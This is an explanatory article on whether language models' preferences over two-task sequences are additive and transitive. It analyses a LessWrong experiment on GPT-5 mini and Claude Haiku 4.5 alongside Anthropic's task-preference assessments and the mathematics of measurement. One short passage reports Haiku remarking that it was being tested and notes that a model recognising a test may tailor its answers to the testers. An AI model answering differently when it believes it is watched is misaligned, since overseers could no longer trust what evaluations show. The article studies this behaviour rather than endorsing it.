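# Additivity and transitivity in language models' preferences over task sequences

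## Choices, ratings and the two properties being tested

A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, is a program that produces text in reply to text. If a researcher offers it two tasks and asks which it would rather do, it will usually name one. Over many such questions, the model nearly always picks some tasks and hardly ever picks others. Researchers call this pattern the model's preferences. A preference here means a disposition to choose one option over another, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. A statistical method can use the choices to compute a number for each task, called its rating.

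A sequence is two or more tasks that the researcher offers as one option, in a stated order. Additivity holds if the sequence's value to the model equals the sum of its tasks' separate values. Transitivity holds if a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Researchers have tested transitivity on many models and several kinds of option, but the direct evidence on additivity over task sequences comes from one small study of two models.

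### Asking a model to choose

That small study is a post on the forum LessWrong, *do llms have stable preferences*. Its prompts ask which of two tasks the model wants to do or, in the version with sequences, which of two ordered pairs of tasks. The twelve tasks include writing a guide to building a cheap water filter, designing a whimsical deep-sea creature and composing a short philosophical poem. The list also has several seriously harmful requests and an opt-out, "Do nothing." The examples below use the water filter, creature and poem tasks with invented numbers.

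The model can decline both options when it answers in free text. If a fixed output format only allows one of the two, the question is a forced choice. Either way, the model never had to carry out the task it picked, so its answers are stated preferences. Strictly, a revealed preference is a choice that the chooser must then act on, but the post calls its ratings "revealed" anyway.

A language model may give different answers to the same question. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so an option with a 70% chance of being named is not chosen three times in ten on average. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured this variation by drawing ten answers to each comparison and calculating the share that agreed with the majority.

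Models also change their answers for reasons that have little to do with chance, such as the order of the options. Ten models in the same work judged which of two summaries was more coherent. When the order was swapped, they chose the same summary in only 53% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Those models are now old, but experimenters still have to design around position bias, the tendency to choose the option listed first (or second) regardless of its content. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare every pair of items in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels on the options and repeated samples in each condition.

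With answers like these, "the model prefers the filter to the poem" has to be a statement about how often the model picks each one. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, uses the usual definition, in which a chooser prefers A to B if it picks A at least half the time.

### From choices to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model turns frequencies into ratings. It gives each option i a number r_i and assumes that the chance of choosing i over j depends only on the difference between their numbers:

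P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Two options with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-rated option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo first used the Bradley-Terry model for chess in the 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. An equivalent form gives each option a positive worth, π_i = exp(r_i), and the chance of choosing i over j is π_i / (π_i + π_j). If the filter has a worth of 4 and the poem a worth of 1, the chance of choosing the filter is 4/5. Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the observed choices most probable. With those ratings, the predicted number of wins for each option equals the number it actually won.

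Thurstone's model, from 1927, assumes that each option's appeal varies around its rating from one occasion to the next, with normally distributed noise, and that the option with the higher appeal at that moment is chosen. The chance of choosing i over j is Φ(r_i − r_j), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, fits the model to the choices of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a term abroad. London gets a rating of 0.982 and Paris 0.561, and the gap of 0.421 implies that 66% choose London. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting those 26 evenly also gives 66%.

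The two models usually fit about equally well, as Hamilton and colleagues note, but their units differ. A third common unit is the Elo point, familiar from chess, which Anthropic used to report Claude Opus 4's task preferences. Elo scores use the Bradley–Terry formula with a larger scale, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

| Gap in ratings | Chance of choosing the higher option, Bradley–Terry | Same gap in Thurstone's model | Bradley–Terry gap in Elo points |
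|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 84% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 347 |
| 3 | 95% | 99.9% | 521 |

Both formulas use only the differences between ratings, so adding 5 to every rating changes no prediction, and the analyst has to choose where zero is. Cattelan sets Stockholm's rating to zero, and the other five universities have positive ratings only because Stockholm was the least popular. If London were set to zero, all the others would be negative. Cattelan points out that two people can make identical choices even if one likes everything on the list and the other dislikes all of it. The LessWrong post sets the opt-out to zero, so a positive rating means the model would usually pick that task over doing nothing.

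The randomness of the choices sets the unit of the scale. If a model picks the filter over the poem 73% of the time, the gap between them is 1. If its answers become less random and it picks the filter 88% of the time, the gap doubles, even though the order of the two tasks hasn't changed. If it picks the filter every time, and these two tasks are the only options, no finite gap fits.

### Transitivity and its degrees

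Completeness requires that the chooser can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. A model that ranks the filter above both the creature and the poem, but will not compare the creature with the poem, has incomplete preferences. Forced choices cannot test completeness because they require an answer for every pair.

If a model picks the filter over the creature and the creature over the poem, its choices are transitive if it also picks the filter over the poem. If it picks the poem over the filter, the three choices form a cycle. Three tasks make three pairs and eight possible patterns of answers. Six of these patterns are rankings and two are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With five tasks, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns are rankings.

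Complete and transitive preferences over a finite set have a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. For the transitive model above, the numbers could be 3 for the filter, 2 for the creature and 1 for the poem. They could also be 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Cyclic preferences have no utility function, because the filter's number would have to be higher than itself. The word "utility" does not imply benefit here.

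Noisy choices need versions of transitivity stated in probabilities, and the literature has several. Let the model pick the filter over the creature 70% of the time and the creature over the poem 80% of the time. The conditions differ in what they require of the remaining pair, filter against poem:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that the filter win at least 50% of the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%, the smaller of the two shares.
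- Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two.
- The Bradley–Terry model requires one exact figure, about 90%, because the gaps between ratings have to add up.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* that any preferences that fit a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model satisfy the strong condition, which implies the moderate and weak ones. If a language model chose filter over poem 60% of the time, it would violate the strong condition without creating a cycle, and its choices therefore could not be explained by one rating per task plus simple noise. A review cited in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* found little evidence that people violate the weak condition but many violations of the strong one, so a language model that fails only the strong test resembles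 people in this respect.

A chooser could also hold several rankings and draw one at random for each answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* treats this as a separate hypothesis, and neither it nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. If a model chooses the filter over the creature 90% of the time, the creature over the poem 90% of the time, and the filter over the poem 50% of the time, its choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. The filter would rank below the creature in only 10% of draws, and the creature below the poem in only 10%, so the filter would have to rank above the poem in at least 80%. Conversely, a mixture of transitive rankings can produce majority choices that form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

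### Additivity, and how it bears on transitivity

Suppose the fitted ratings, with the opt-out at zero, are 2.0 for the filter, 1.5 for the creature and 0.5 for the poem. If values add, the filter followed by the creature is worth 3.5, the filter followed by the poem 2.5, and the creature followed by the poem 2.0. These sums give testable predictions. The model should choose filter-then-creature over creature-then-poem 82% of the time, because their values differ by 1.5, and should split evenly between creature-then-poem and the filter alone. The order of tasks within a sequence should make no difference. Adding a task rated −1 to any sequence should lower the sequence's value by exactly 1. Values should be expected to add only under certain conditions, chiefly that doing one task doesn't change the worth of the other.

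The choice of zero matters when ratings are summed. Adding 1 to every rating, including those of sequences, doesn't change the predicted choices, but the ratings for the filter and the creature now sum to 5.5 while their sequence is rated 4.5. Additivity makes sense only if there is a good reason to assign some option the value zero. Doing nothing is the natural candidate, since doing nothing and then writing the filter guide should be worth the same as just writing the guide.

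The unit of the ratings can also differ when single tasks and sequences come from separate experiments. Cattelan's rule is that two sets of comparisons can be combined only if they share at least one object. A shared opt-out would give both sets the same zero, but it would not equalize the noise. If a model answers less consistently when the options are long, its sequence ratings will be closer together, and a model with perfectly additive preferences will seem to value a sequence at less than the sum of its tasks.

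If a chooser compares sequences by summing task values, its choices are transitive, because each sequence has a single total and totals can be ranked. With Bradley–Terry noise added, its choices satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. But transitive choices need not be additive. Suppose a model values a sequence by its best task alone, and rates filter-then-creature and filter-then-poem at 2.0 each and creature-then-poem at 1.5. These ratings form a ranking with one tie and no cycle. Adding task values could produce that tie only if the creature and the poem had equal values, but this model prefers the creature to the poem.

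Averaging is harder to detect because it can look like a change of unit. A model that values a sequence at the mean of its tasks rates the three sequences at 1.75, 1.25 and 1.0, exactly half their sums, so comparisons among two-task sequences alone cannot distinguish it from an additive model. Comparisons across lengths can, since the averaging model prefers the filter alone (2.0) to the filter followed by the creature (1.75), and the additive model prefers the reverse. A systematic cycle among sequences would refute both additivity and transitivity, but a failure of additivity does not show whether cycles exist.

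### Why ratings cannot reveal a cycle

Fitted ratings can't show whether a model's choices are transitive, because any list of numbers forms a ranking, whatever the choices behind it. Suppose a model compares each pair of the three tasks 100 times and picks filter over creature, creature over poem, and poem over filter, each by 70 to 30. Every task wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if the model were indifferent. This happens because, as Hamilton and colleagues show, the fit depends on the choices only through each option's total wins, and reversing a cycle leaves every total unchanged. In a list of twelve tasks, the same cycle could go unnoticed among ratings that look orderly.

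A transitivity check has to use the raw choices. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes reporting an "intransitivity ratio" as a quality measure for any ranking that comes from pairwise choices. Liu and colleagues drew random sets of five items and measured the share of sets without a cycle. On the summaries, this share ranged from 82.5% to 96.2% across their ten models when they answered directly, compared with about 12% for random choices.

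I would be wrong to leave that figure alone, however, since position bias can inflate it.

Mistral-7B scored 95.1%, but it chose the same summary in only 59.9% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places. If items were always presented in a fixed order, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfectly consistent ranking regardless of their content. Chawla and colleagues vary the order and measure how far the share for the outer pair falls below the larger of the other two shares, then average that shortfall over all triples. In the example with shares of 70%, 80% and 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

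### Why researchers ask

One reason to test additivity is that it would let comparisons between single tasks predict comparisons between sequences. Twelve tasks make 66 pairs, but the 132 ordered sequences of two different tasks make 8,646. Additivity would not show that choices also predict other behavior. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but did not consistently predict how well they performed tasks.

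The same paper is motivated by the safety concern that AI systems might develop goals independent of what their developers intended. A stable ranking of outcomes would make the idea of such goals more concrete. An agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it poorer.

On AI welfare, the LessWrong post argues that anyone who thinks satisfying a being's preferences matters morally needs those preferences to stay stable long enough to be satisfied. It also warns that a model may be answering as a persona would, in which case the ratings describe the persona.

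## The experiment on two-task sequences

Robert Gambee's March 2026 LessWrong post, *do llms have stable preferences*, extends a test that Anthropic had run on single tasks. Gambee reused ten of Anthropic's tasks and set the zero point in much the same way, then asked two models about sequences as well. Some oddities in his results may come from the parts of the original test he kept and the parts he changed.

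### Anthropic's comparisons of single tasks

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a long document describing how the company tested the model, included an assessment of the model's possible welfare. Part of that assessment covered its preferences between tasks. The tasks came from a synthetic dataset and varied in difficulty, topic, type of work and expected impact (positive, neutral or negative). The dataset also had free-choice tasks, such as "Do anything you like," and opt-out tasks, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction." Anthropic showed Opus 4 two tasks at a time and told it to complete the one it preferred, so these were revealed preferences in the strict sense. Over 75 rounds, tasks gained or lost Elo points depending on whether Opus 4 picked them. Anthropic used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as the neutral point.

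Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks. Of these, 87.2% rated below the neutral point, compared with 7.9% of tasks with positive impact. Opus 4 also favored free choice over prescribed tasks and, more weakly, easy tasks over hard ones, but showed no consistent preference among topics or types of work. About 90% of the positive and neutral tasks rated above opting out. Since harmful requests are fairly rare in real use, Anthropic took this to suggest that most of what people ask Opus 4 to do fits its preferences.

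Anthropic's 2026 system cards still cover task preferences. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the 20 highest-rated and 20 lowest-rated tasks of four models. The lowest-rated tasks were similar across models and mostly involved harassment, sabotage and hacking. The highest-rated tasks varied more. Haiku 4.5, also one of Gambee's two models, tended to favor technical work such as debugging and mathematical proofs, while Mythos Preview tended to favor philosophical and creative projects. Mythos Preview also disfavored simple, well-defined tasks, whereas Opus 4 slightly favored easy ones. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the card, gives the number of tasks as 3,600 and lists difficulty, helpfulness and harmlessness among the strongest predictors of preference. When Anthropic reduced a task about inventing a language to writing a simple vocabulary list, the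 task lost much of its appeal.

The wording of the question also affected how Mythos Preview's task ratings correlated with patterns of internal activity that represent emotion concepts. Under the standard formal wording, Anthropic found the highest correlation for the "awestruck" pattern, at 0.50. When the question was which task would be most helpful, the "desperate" pattern had the highest correlation, at 0.48. Anthropic also measured the model's consistency in choosing between situations, such as between a change in its own circumstances and a chance to be helpful. It asked each question 30 times in different wordings and orders, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer 8% of the time.

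In a June system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also has a section on task preferences. According to its welfare summary, Mythos 5.1 often remarks that it may describe its circumstances positively only because training taught it to. Models may also state particular task preferences only because of their training.

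### What Gambee changed

Gambee's list has twelve options. Five are harmless tasks that Opus 4 had rated highly: the water filter guide, the deep-sea creature, the philosophical poem, a monologue by a time traveler, and an art installation that conveys the senses of a non-human animal. Five are harmful tasks that Opus 4 had rated very low, including a Holocaust-denial narrative, a lethal engineered virus, and a plan to sabotage nuclear power plants. The other two are "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like." Gambee describes the ten tasks as Opus 4's five most and five least preferred, but Anthropic presents them only as samples of its highest- and lowest-rated tasks. Either way, none of the ten comes from the middle of the scale.

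Gambee gave the comparisons to GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using five prompt templates to make the results less dependent on one wording. For single tasks, he used two response formats. In the free-text format, the model could write up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, identified which option it had picked, if any. In the structured format, the model had to choose an option and return its choice as machine-readable data. Gambee explains that forcing a choice gives more information about disliked tasks but may bias the responses. Because of limited resources, he tested sequences only in the structured format.

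Two differences from Anthropic's method affect how to read the results. Gambee's models, unlike Opus 4, did not have to do the tasks they picked, so picking a two-task sequence meant no extra work. Gambee also set zero at the rating of one phrase, "Do nothing," whereas Anthropic averaged several opt-out tasks. A single phrase is a less reliable zero point, because any peculiarity in how a model responds to it shifts every other rating. He describes this option as ending the conversation, although that isn't part of its wording. If it did end the conversation, no task could follow it, and "do nothing, then write the poem" would not be worth the same as the poem.

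### The same signs but different sizes

Both models gave each single task a rating of the same sign in both formats, so they rated the same tasks as better than doing nothing and the same tasks as worse. The sizes of the ratings often differed substantially.

A model that answers more consistently gets larger ratings throughout, so differences in the size of two models' ratings are weaker evidence of different preferences than they may appear. Dividing one model's ratings by the other's would show whether they differ only by a constant factor. Gambee doesn't report that comparison.

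Ratings far from zero are also hard to estimate precisely. If a harmful task loses to doing nothing in 99 of 100 comparisons, their ratings differ by 4.6, but if it loses in 999 of 1,000, they differ by 6.9. A few stray answers can move a rating that far, and the models almost always avoid five of the ten tasks.

The difference between formats is harder to dismiss. Gambee estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the recorded answers and refits the ratings each time to see how much they vary. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which left fewer comparisons among those tasks and made their intervals much wider. Even so, the free-text and structured intervals did not overlap for some tasks, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Gambee speculates that free text gives the model more room to reason before it chooses.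 A common change of unit could again explain part of the difference.

This matters for additivity because the sums come from the single-task ratings. If the two formats differ by more than a change of unit, their sums give different predictions for the same sequence, and the sequence's rating can match at most one. In the caption for the comparison of sums and sequences, Gambee does not specify which format supplied the single-task ratings. The structured ratings would be the natural choice, since all the sequence data are structured.

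### How well the sums predicted the sequences

For each sequence, Gambee added the two tasks' single-task ratings and plotted the sum against the sequence's rating from the two-task experiment. The sums and sequence ratings clearly correlate, though he calls the correlation "far from perfect."

A correlation is a much weaker finding than additivity because it measures only how closely the points follow some rising straight line, whereas additivity requires every sequence's rating to equal its sum. Noisier answers to longer options can lower the slope below 1 even if preferences are additive. But a sum of zero should still correspond to a rating of zero, and the points should still follow a straight line.

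The choice of tasks also makes a correlation easy to obtain. Suppose a model rated the five harmless tasks equally, rated the five harmful tasks equally, and gave every sequence with one or two harmful tasks the same low rating. Across the 90 ordered sequences of two different tasks, its ratings would correlate with the sums at 0.80, even though it was not adding anything. A stricter test would use only sequences of harmless tasks, where the difference between acceptable and unacceptable requests cannot produce the correlation.

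GPT-5 mini's ratings do curve away from the straight line, which predicts ratings that are too low for sequences of the tasks the model dislikes most and too high for sequences of tasks it is closer to neutral about. Changing the unit changes the line's slope, and changing the zero moves it up or down, but neither can make it curve. This pattern therefore counts against additivity even if the unit and zero are uncertain.

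It could arise in at least two ways. GPT-5 mini might treat a sequence as unacceptable once it contains one serious harm, so that a second makes little difference. If two tasks rated −5 formed a sequence rated −6, for instance, the points would flatten out at the bottom of the plot. Alternatively, GPT-5 mini might answer almost at random when the structured format makes it pick between two terrible sequences. The ratings of those sequences would then be close together even if the model preferred some of them to others.

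The post is an abridged write-up, and Gambee refers readers to GitHub for the code and further details. The post doesn't report a correlation coefficient, the slope and intercept of a fitted line, a test of task order, or a count of cycles. Gambee also doesn't mention swapping the positions of the two options. If they weren't swapped, some of the apparent inconsistency (or consistency) could be position bias.

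### Haiku and the option of doing nothing

The opt-out is the outlier in Haiku's results. Haiku rates doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks.

This cannot happen if values add. If doing nothing is rated zero, any task that Haiku prefers to it has a positive rating. The sum of two positive ratings is larger than either one, so Haiku should choose a sequence of two such tasks over doing nothing more reliably than it chooses either task alone.

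In the invented ratings from earlier, the filter guide is worth 2.0 and the creature 1.5, so the sequence should be worth 3.5, and Haiku should choose it over doing nothing 97% of the time. If the sequence were actually rated −0.5, Haiku would choose it only 38% of the time. Adding the creature would then have reduced the option's value by 2.5, even though the creature is worth 1.5 on its own.

A change of unit can't explain this, because it can shrink a rating but can't change its sign. The uncertainty about which format supplied the single-task ratings doesn't matter here, since the signs were the same in both formats. Haiku also can't be averaging the two tasks, or counting only the better or the worse one, because all three rules give a positive value when both tasks are positive.

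One possible explanation is that Haiku applies a fixed penalty for having a second task. In the example, a penalty of 4 would turn the expected 3.5 into −0.5. Every two-task sequence would carry the same penalty, so it would cancel whenever Haiku compared one sequence with another. Those comparisons could be perfectly additive, and only the comparison with doing nothing would depart from additivity. That would fit Gambee's description of the opt-out as an outlier in an otherwise correlated set.

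The value of doing nothing may also have changed between the two experiments. "Do nothing" is very short, and it may look different beside two long task descriptions than beside one. Because Gambee fixes its rating at zero in both experiments, an increase in its appeal would appear as an equal drop in the rating of every sequence. His data cannot distinguish this from a fixed penalty.

Offering Haiku a choice between a single task and a sequence would distinguish the two explanations. If adding a second task lowers the sequence's value by 4, Haiku should choose the filter guide alone (2.0) over the filter guide followed by the creature task (−0.5) about 92% of the time. If only the appeal of doing nothing has changed, the sequence keeps its value of 3.5, and Haiku should choose it over the filter guide alone 82% of the time.

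The same comparison would show whether Haiku's choices contain a cycle. In this example, Haiku prefers the filter to doing nothing and prefers doing nothing to the sequence. The three choices would form a cycle if it also preferred the sequence to the filter, but a consistent ranking with the sequence at the bottom if it preferred the filter. Gambee compared single tasks with single tasks and sequences with sequences, so his results don't show whether there is a cycle.

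The reversal might instead come from the statistical model. A Bradley–Terry rating depends on an option's record against all its opponents, so it can disagree with a direct comparison. In a hypothetical example with 100 comparisons per pair, a harmless sequence beats doing nothing 52 to 48. Doing nothing beats a harmful sequence 100 to 0, but the harmless sequence beats the harmful one only 90 to 10, perhaps because Haiku answers less consistently when both options are long. Doing nothing then has 148 wins and the harmless sequence 142, so the fitted model ranks doing nothing higher, although it lost the direct comparison.

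This effect can be larger in the sequence experiment. Five of the twelve single options are harmful, but 90 of the 132 possible ordered sequences of two different options contain at least one harmful task. An option that wins easily against harmful opponents therefore gains more when it is compared with sequences. The raw counts from comparisons between doing nothing and harmless sequences would show whether Haiku really chose to do nothing.

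The reversal could also be due to chance. Gambee describes a bootstrap for the single-task ratings but not for the sequences. Every instance of the reversal depends on the same estimate of the opt-out's rating, so its appearance across many tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. If that estimate is too high, all the harmless sequences fall below it together.

### Haiku's remarks about being tested

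In one free-text answer, Haiku had to choose between the Holocaust-denial narrative and a plan to fill school curricula with extremist ideology. It declined both, describing them as "requests designed to test whether I'll cooperate with harmful framing," and added that it had no hidden preferences between bad options. Gambee says he picked this example for effect and did not study the matter in depth. GPT-5 mini made no comparable remarks, but Gambee rightly notes that this doesn't prove it was unaware of the test.

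A model that recognizes a test may give the answers it thinks the testers want, which may not match what it would choose elsewhere. As the quoted refusal shows, Haiku could refuse in free text, but the structured format required an answer to the same kind of question, and the analysis turned those answers into ratings. If Haiku has no preference between two harmful options, its forced choices between them reflect chance, position or wording. All the sequence data come from this format, and most of the possible sequences include a harmful task.

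### Do the preferences "combine coherently"?

Gambee concludes that preferences for individual tasks "combine coherently" when a model considers sequences, and that this is consistent with models having stable wants. But he thinks the effect of response format undermines the claim that models have consistent preferences like those of people. He suggests that a change in framing may change the persona that answers.

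The correlation supports a modest version of the claim that the models combine preferences coherently. For both models, sequences of higher-rated tasks tended to get higher ratings, so the answers to long options were not arbitrary. But the correlation shows little more than this, because tasks this different would produce one under many rules other than addition. The more specific results are evidence against additivity, since GPT-5 mini's ratings curve away from a line and Haiku's harmless sequences fall on the wrong side of zero. Gambee treats the response format as evidence against stable preferences, but Haiku's reversal is also evidence against them.

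The reversal is also the result that matters most in practice, if a larger study confirms it. Anthropic based its suggestion that most real use suits Opus 4 on comparisons between single tasks and opting out, but people often give a model several tasks in a row. If Haiku's pattern is real, a model could prefer each of those tasks to doing nothing and still prefer doing nothing to the whole series.

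## When the values of tasks should add up

It is not necessarily a mistake for a model to like each of two tasks but prefer doing nothing to doing both. Someone who enjoys a film may not want to watch two in a row. In the 1960s, economists and mathematical psychologists worked out when preferences among combinations can come from adding up the values of the parts. Their conditions involve only choices, so an experimenter can test them without relying on ratings.

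### Independence and double cancellation

The pair (A, Y) denotes the sequence with task A first and task Y second. Two-task sequences have additive values if each task can be given two numbers, f for when it comes first and g for when it comes second, so that the model always prefers the sequence with the larger total. The total for (A, Y) is f(A) + g(Y).

Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of when such numbers exist. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, credit the economist Gérard Debreu, who proved the main result in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey, who proved it in 1964 from weaker assumptions. Their work answered an objection raised in 1940 by most members of a British scientific commission, who declared fundamental measurement impossible in psychology. Psychologists had no operation like laying two rods end to end, which shows directly that lengths add. Conjoint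 measurement needs only an ordering of combinations, such as an animal's preferences among amounts of food at various delays. Tasks allow both approaches, because they can be done one after another, much as rods can be laid end to end.

The basic condition is independence, which means that a model's preference between two tasks in one position must not depend on which task fills the other position. For example, if a model prefers doing the poem first to doing the filter guide first when the second task is the same, it must keep that preference whatever the second task is. Additive values guarantee independence because the shared task adds the same number to both totals and cancels.

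Independence is not enough when there are only two places. Suppose a model finds (A, Y) at least as good as (B, X), and (B, Z) at least as good as (C, Y). If its values are additive, then

f(A) + g(Y) ≥ f(B) + g(X)

f(B) + g(Z) ≥ f(C) + g(Y)

Adding the two lines gives

f(A) + g(Y) + f(B) + g(Z) ≥ f(B) + g(X) + f(C) + g(Y)

Both sides contain f(B) and g(Y). Without them, what remains is

f(A) + g(Z) ≥ f(C) + g(X)

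so the model must find (A, Z) at least as good as (C, X). This is double cancellation, and it appears as the third of four axioms in the version of the theory that Luce gave in *A "Fundamental" Axiomatization of Multiplicative Power Relations Among Three Variables* (1965).

The condition is easier to follow as a statement about improvements. If changing X to Y in the second place matters at least as much as changing A to B in the first, and changing Y to Z matters at least as much as changing B to C, then changing X to Z must matter at least as much as changing A to C. The following ranking of nine sequences, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), breaks that rule:

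| First task | Then X | Then Y | Then Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so independence holds. But (A, Y) beats (B, X) by 3 to 2 and (B, Z) beats (C, Y) by 8 to 7, while (A, Z) loses to (C, X) by 4 to 6. Although the ranking is transitive, no choice of numbers for f and g can produce it.

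With three or more places, double cancellation is not a separate requirement. Debreu showed that, given continuity, a chooser has additive values if at least three places matter and preferences over any group of places don't depend on what fills the rest. Three-task sequences would therefore be simpler to test than pairs in one way. But the result depends on a rich supply of options. Gonzales gives an example in which independence does not imply the equality version of double cancellation, known as the Thomsen condition, because only two of the places are "solvable."

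Solvability means that for any sequence and any new first task, some second task makes the new sequence exactly equal in value to the original. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky later weakened this condition in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), requiring such a task only when one candidate makes the new sequence better than the original and another makes it worse. Gambee's list of twelve options, with nothing from the middle of the scale, is unlikely to meet even the weaker condition. On such a short list, independence and double cancellation are necessary for additive values but do not guarantee them. The full set of conditions also includes longer cancellations of the same kind. The choices may also fit more than one set of values. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when choices over finite sets determine the values uniquely, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

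The theory also makes an Archimedean assumption, that no value is infinitely larger than another. A model might reasonably violate this by refusing every option that contains a lethal virus, however many pleasant tasks come with it. No finite penalty describes that refusal. An experiment on pairs can't distinguish it from a large penalty, because a pair never includes enough pleasant tasks to outweigh a large penalty.

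### One scale for both places

Conjoint measurement allows a task's value to depend on its position in the sequence. The deep-sea creature task might be worth 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, perhaps because the model prefers to start with something inventive. The values would still add up, but the model's rating of the task on its own couldn't equal both. Gambee's sums rest on the stronger assumption that a task has the same value alone, first or second.

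A simple check is to reverse the order. If a model is indifferent between A followed by B and B followed by A, for every pair of tasks, then

f(A) + g(B) = f(B) + g(A), and so f(A) − g(A) = f(B) − g(B)

The difference between a task's two values is therefore the same for every task. If doing nothing has a value of zero on both f and g, that difference is zero, so f and g are the same scale.

When order matters, a single scale may still apply to tasks in both positions, with later tasks counting for less. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied this for consumption programs that continue forever. He showed that impatience follows, at least for broad classes of programs, from postulates that do not mention it: continuity, sensitivity, stationarity, no complementarity between periods, and the existence of a best and a worst program. Sensitivity means that changing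 only the first period's consumption can change a program's utility.

Stationarity is the one that ties the periods to a common scale. If two programs begin with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving everything else forward must not change which one the chooser prefers. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates it with apples: someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired technical gaps in the original proof and used a weaker form of independence, which only requires that trade-offs between the first two periods not depend on later ones. With some technical conditions, the value of a program is then

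u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

where u is one utility function for all periods and ρ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Koopmans' programs are infinite, so removing the first period leaves another infinite program, whereas removing the first task from a pair leaves a single task. A version for language models would therefore compare a model's preferences over pairs with its preferences over three-task sequences. If a model prefers one pair to another, that preference should hold when the experimenter adds the same task before both pairs, or after both. If both checks hold, and the set of tasks is rich enough to determine the values, then the values in each position are a constant multiple of those in the position before, up to the choice of zero.

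With a discount factor of 0.9, a poem worth 2 followed by a filter guide worth 1.5 has a total value of 3.35, and the reverse order has a total of 3.3. An impatient model would do what it likes first and put off what it dislikes. In an infinite program, the discount factor has to be below 1 because otherwise the total would generally not converge to a finite number. The discount factor for a short sequence can be above 1, so a model could give the last task more weight without being inconsistent.

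### Ratings and trade-offs may give different numbers

Conjoint measurement derives values from trade-offs, that is, from how much better the second task must be to make up for a worse first one, whereas the Bradley–Terry model derives them from how often the language model picks each option. The values from the two methods need not agree.

Luce examined a physical case of the same problem. An experimenter can measure mass by combining objects on a balance, or derive a mass scale from how moving objects rank by kinetic energy, ½mv². The logarithm of kinetic energy is log m + 2 log v plus a constant, so the ranking has an additive form even though a mass can't be added to a speed. Luce notes that, without a further assumption, the two mass scales need only rank objects in the same order or in reverse order.

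This affects how to interpret GPT-5 mini's results, in which the ratings of sequences curve away from a straight line when plotted against the sums of their tasks' ratings. Suppose each harmful task has a hidden penalty, penalties add, and an option's rating is minus the square root of its total penalty. Two tasks with penalties of 25 each have ratings of −5. Together they have a penalty of 50 and a rating of about −7.1, although their separate ratings sum to −10. A model with these ratings would satisfy independence and double cancellation across its harmful tasks. The curve therefore shows that the ratings don't add, but only the pattern of choices among sequences could rule out some other set of numbers that do.

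No such rescaling can explain why Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing above sequences made up of tasks it liked, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the options leaves the same ones above doing nothing.

### Sum, average and worst task

Adding is only one rule that a model might follow. The table uses new invented ratings for four tasks, again with doing nothing at zero: 2 for the poem, 1.5 for the filter guide, −4 for the Holocaust-denial narrative and −5 for the plan to sabotage nuclear plants. It gives the value of each of the six possible pairs, ignoring order, under a sum, an average, and a rule that counts only the worst task.

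| Pair | Sum | Average | Worst task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, filter | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Poem, denial | −2.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Filter, denial | −2.5 | −1.25 | −4.0 |
| Poem, sabotage | −3.0 | −1.5 | −5.0 |
| Filter, sabotage | −3.5 | −1.75 | −5.0 |
| Denial, sabotage | −9.0 | −4.5 | −5.0 |

Because every average is half the corresponding sum, those two rules put the pairs in the same order.

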